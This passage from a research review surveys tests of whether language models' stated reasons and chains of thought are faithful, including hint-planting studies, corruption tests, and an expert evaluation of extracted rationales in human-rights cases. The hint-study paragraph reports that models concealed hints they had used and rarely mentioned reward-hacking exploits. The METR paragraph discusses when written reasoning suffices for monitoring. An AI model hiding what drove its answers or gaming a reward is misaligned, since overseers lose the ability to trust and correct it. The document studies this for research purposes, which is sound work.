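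The tests can disagree this much without all being wrong, because they check different things. Paraphrasing checks whether a model ignores the wording of its reasoning, while adding a mistake checks whether it uses the content. Parcalabescu and Frank also applied the word-insertion test to explanations written after the answer, and the other tests to reasoning written before it.

Another objection applies to tests that corrupt the reasoning. A model that answers a question just as well without written reasoning may ignore a planted mistake because it worked out the answer from the question. The original reasoning could still accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

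### Replies to the argument

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) instead treats this kind of self-consistency check as a way to measure faithfulness. If a model's explanation lists certain words as important, the model shouldn't be able to make the same prediction without them. On film reviews and similar texts, the most faithful kind of explanation differed from model to model. For Llama 2 it was an edited text that would change the verdict, for Mistral a list of important words, and for Falcon 40B a redacted text.

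This reply works for tests that obtain a new verdict on a changed input. If deleting a slur reliably turns "toxic" into "non-toxic", the slur influenced the verdict, however the model processed it. The test still doesn't show whether the model responded to the word's meaning or just to a spelling that often appears in abuse. The reply doesn't justify using ArC as a test of faithfulness, because ArC only collects the model's later assessments of its reasons.

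Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't require editing the input. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then calculates how similar the two patterns are. They found that its results varied little between runs, but they think it too measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies the concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing, subtracts them from the model's internal activity, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. A large drop is evidence that the shared concepts helped produce the answer. But the method removes them all together, so it can't show which stated reason mattered. The model may also need some of them just to understand the question. Subtracting an equal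 number of unrelated concepts would give a baseline.

### Why passing is weak evidence

A model can state a reason that it didn't use to reach its verdict. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) addresses this problem for models that write a structured summary before deciding, where a fixed rule determines which decision the summary implies. For a toxicity verdict, the summary might be a checklist that reads "slur, yes; threat, no". If the model then answers "toxic", its verdict agrees with the checklist, but it may have based the verdict directly on the comment without using the checklist. In the stronger test, you also change the checklist to "slur, no" and have the model decide again. The model passes only if its first verdict fits the original checklist and its new verdict fits the edited one.

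The value of a pass depends on how often unfaithful explanations pass too. If faithful explanations pass a test 90% of the time and unfaithful ones 70%, a pass raises the chance that an explanation is faithful from 50% to only 56%, whereas a failure lowers it to 25%. If unfaithful explanations passed just 10% of the time, a pass would raise that chance to 90%. These pass rates are invented. To measure real ones, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful.

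### Planted hints

You can partly test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that could sway the model's answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that contained a bias, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the answer was always (A). If the bias changed a model's answer but the model's reasoning didn't mention it, they counted the reasoning as unfaithful.

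Agarwal and colleagues illustrate how convincing such reasoning can be with the sentence "David Silva took a throw in." A model chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws. The facts about football were the same both times, so they can't explain both answers.

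In April 2025, Anthropic reported a similar test of two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The researchers added hints to the prompts, some correct and some deliberately wrong, and checked whether a model that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Further training helped at first, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the rate levelled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another. Models that learned to exploit a flaw in a scoring system mentioned the exploit in fewer than 2% of cases.

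These results show that a model's reasoning can omit something that changed its answer, but they are weaker evidence that the reasons it gave were false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava) argues that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests. Larger reasoning budgets raised the rate at which models mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. But a larger budget also gives a model more chances to mention the hint, so this doesn't mean that a single ordinary answer would mention it. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model can't report a bias it hasn't recognised, and it may not recognise one when the only clue is that every example has the answer (A).

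Whether the omission matters depends on what the reasoning is used for. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes that reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. Copying a hint takes so little work that a model doesn't need to write anything down, while a complicated scheme may be hard to carry out without written steps. That helps someone watching for complicated schemes, but not a user whose comment a model removed because of an unstated bias, since a bias may require no written steps.

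The percentages also depend on how researchers count mentions. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same cases, which were a search for key phrases, that search combined with a language model, and Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the resulting faithfulness rates for the 10,276 cases differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was an answer suggested by a user, Cohen's kappa between methods was as low as 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore come entirely from how they counted. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness also varies with where and how a cue reaches the model.

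### Scoring the tests themselves

Planting a hint reveals one cause of a model's answer, but it doesn't provide an explanation known to be faithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) constructed such explanations by changing what a model treats as true. For example, one copy of the model treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another treats London as the capital. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful for the Berlin copy but not for the London copy.

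A faithfulness test applied to the Berlin copy should score the Berlin explanation higher than the London one. The test's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs for which it does. Zaman and Srivastava measured it for the models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on four kinds of question.

| Test | Lowest of eight results | Highest of eight results |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.286 | 0.752 |
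| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Add a mistake to the reasoning | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| Simulatability | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| Insert words into the input | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In Zaman and Srivastava's table, paraphrasing scores above 0.5, the score expected from a coin toss, across all models and tasks, although they write that no test does. The difference is sometimes slight, and it is statistically significant in five of the eight results. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, no test was significantly better than chance.

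The scores near zero make the tests look worse than they are, because a pair counts as correct only if the faithful explanation scores strictly higher. Every tie therefore counts as a mistake, and tests that return only pass or fail produce many ties. When Zaman and Srivastava measured the change in the answer's probability instead, the diagnosticity of the dots test on fact-checking questions rose from 0.008 to 0.824 for Qwen. Tests of stated reasons should therefore record whether the verdict flips and, where the model provides probabilities, how much the verdict's probability changes.

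The labels in this experiment aren't fully reliable either. Zaman and Srivastava mostly changed a model's beliefs through its prompt, without retraining it. They checked whether this had worked by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the model than the other one. On questions about analogies between cities and countries, it was more predictable less than half the time. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores all come from those questions, so its 0.939 may not mean much.

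*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) uses tasks in which a model's output reveals the intermediate steps it must have carried out. Both whole chains of thought and single steps can then be labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled chains from ten models and 13 tasks. The paper scores each test by AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen faithful example above an unfaithful one. Most tests scored close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and they did worse on longer chains. The best test for whole chains reached 0.70, and a different test was best for single steps, at 0.59. Neither did well in the other setting, and both needed a lot of computing.

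The figure for single steps is more relevant here because a stated reason is more like a step than a whole chain. It may not carry over exactly to toxicity verdicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that "ground-truth" labels of faithfulness depend on the tasks researchers build to obtain them.

Some benchmarks use human labels instead. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), the results of removing steps from the reasoning agreed with people's labels at a kappa of only −0.08 to 0.15 across four models on logic questions. Adding mistakes gave higher agreement, from 0.06 to 0.30. Random guessing had a kappa as far from zero as −0.15, so small differences between tests aren't informative. It is unclear whether the tests or the labels are wrong. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't recognise faithfulness by reading an explanation,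 some of these labels may reflect how plausible the reasoning seemed.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reanalysed a benchmark with human labels and found that its documentation had mixed up the codes for correct and incorrect answers. Researchers who relied on the documentation would have swapped the two groups without noticing. This would have mattered because the study found that test scores fail to detect unfaithful reasoning when the model's answer is wrong.

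A statistically significant result can also rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models when there was already evidence that one was more faithful. All its measures distinguished the models significantly, but one measure of necessity ranked them in the opposite order from what that evidence suggested.

### Do the tests agree with each other?

If several tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers had each model write several chains of thought per question, then trained it to prefer the one that scored highest on a chosen test.

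Lanham and colleagues' four tests corrupt the written reasoning. Training on one of these tests raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests were unrelated, you would expect about 36 in each case. The tests are therefore related, but too loosely for one to replace another.

Training on Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test carried over more reliably. It improved scores on the corruption tests in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. In the opposite direction, training on the most effective of the four corruption tests raised the average unlearning score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues suggest the unlearning test as the better target for training.

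Sun and colleagues also read some of the chains to see what had improved. Models trained on the unlearning test stated the relevant facts more explicitly, and those trained on the corruption tests usually gave reasoning that fitted the answer better. Both changes are welcome, but a model could make either without becoming better at reporting what influenced its answer.

### Legal experts and the European Court of Human Rights

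None of these tests measures whether a reason supports a verdict, but experts can judge that. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) compared expert judgement with measured faithfulness in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*. They trained a classifier called LEGAL-BERT to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77. The classifier doesn't write reasons, so they used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages that seemed to matter most to its predictions.

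The researchers measured whether the classifier remained confident when it received only those passages. If p is its confidence in its original prediction, then

sufficiency = 1 − the drop in p when only the passages remain

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of a blank text) / (1 − sufficiency of a blank text)

If p rises, the drop counts as zero. Suppose p is 0.9 for the full case, 0.8 for the passages alone and 0.5 for a blank text. The passages then have a sufficiency of 1 − (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.9, and the blank text has 1 − (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6, so normalised sufficiency is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. Unlike in ERASER, a higher score is better.

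A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases, without any other context, and judged whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to reach it.

| | MaRC | ISR | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness (effect of removing the passages) | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Cases that failed on both support and sufficiency | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Not judged |

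MaRC had the best faithfulness scores of the methods tested, yet the expert rejected its passages on both counts in seven cases out of ten. Many of the extracts were fragments that no lawyer could use, such as "agreement . 7 . on" or "stated that, based". The passages another expert picked by hand from the same cases were shorter in total (3,959 tokens against MaRC's 5,183) and were sufficient far more often.

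The classifier may have relied on fragments, which would mean that the extracts were faithful and its grounds were bad, but the faithfulness scores aren't reliable enough to establish this. MaRC is designed to find sufficient and comprehensive passages, so it is bound to score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. ISR's sufficiency was barely better than random. When Namazov and colleagues tested faithfulness another way, by removing the passages and retraining the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC, but neither came first. A case reduced to fragments is also unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which is the problem Hase and colleagues described.

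Expert reading is expensive, so the researchers tried replacing the expert with language models. Three models judged 30 sets of passages from MaRC, ISR and the expert who had worked by hand. Without examples to learn from, their agreement with the expert on sufficiency, measured by Cohen's kappa, was −0.03 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.22 for Mixtral 8x7B and 0.40 for Llama 3.1 70B. Even Llama's result had a wide confidence interval, from 0.05 to 0.71. Agreement on whether the passages supported a violation ranged from −0.23 to 0.29.

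These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5 matched people almost perfectly when judging explanations about persuasive images, although those explanations were complete sentences and the question was simpler. The legal comparison also depends on one expert's reading of ten cases, and nobody checked whether a second expert would have judged the same passages sufficient.
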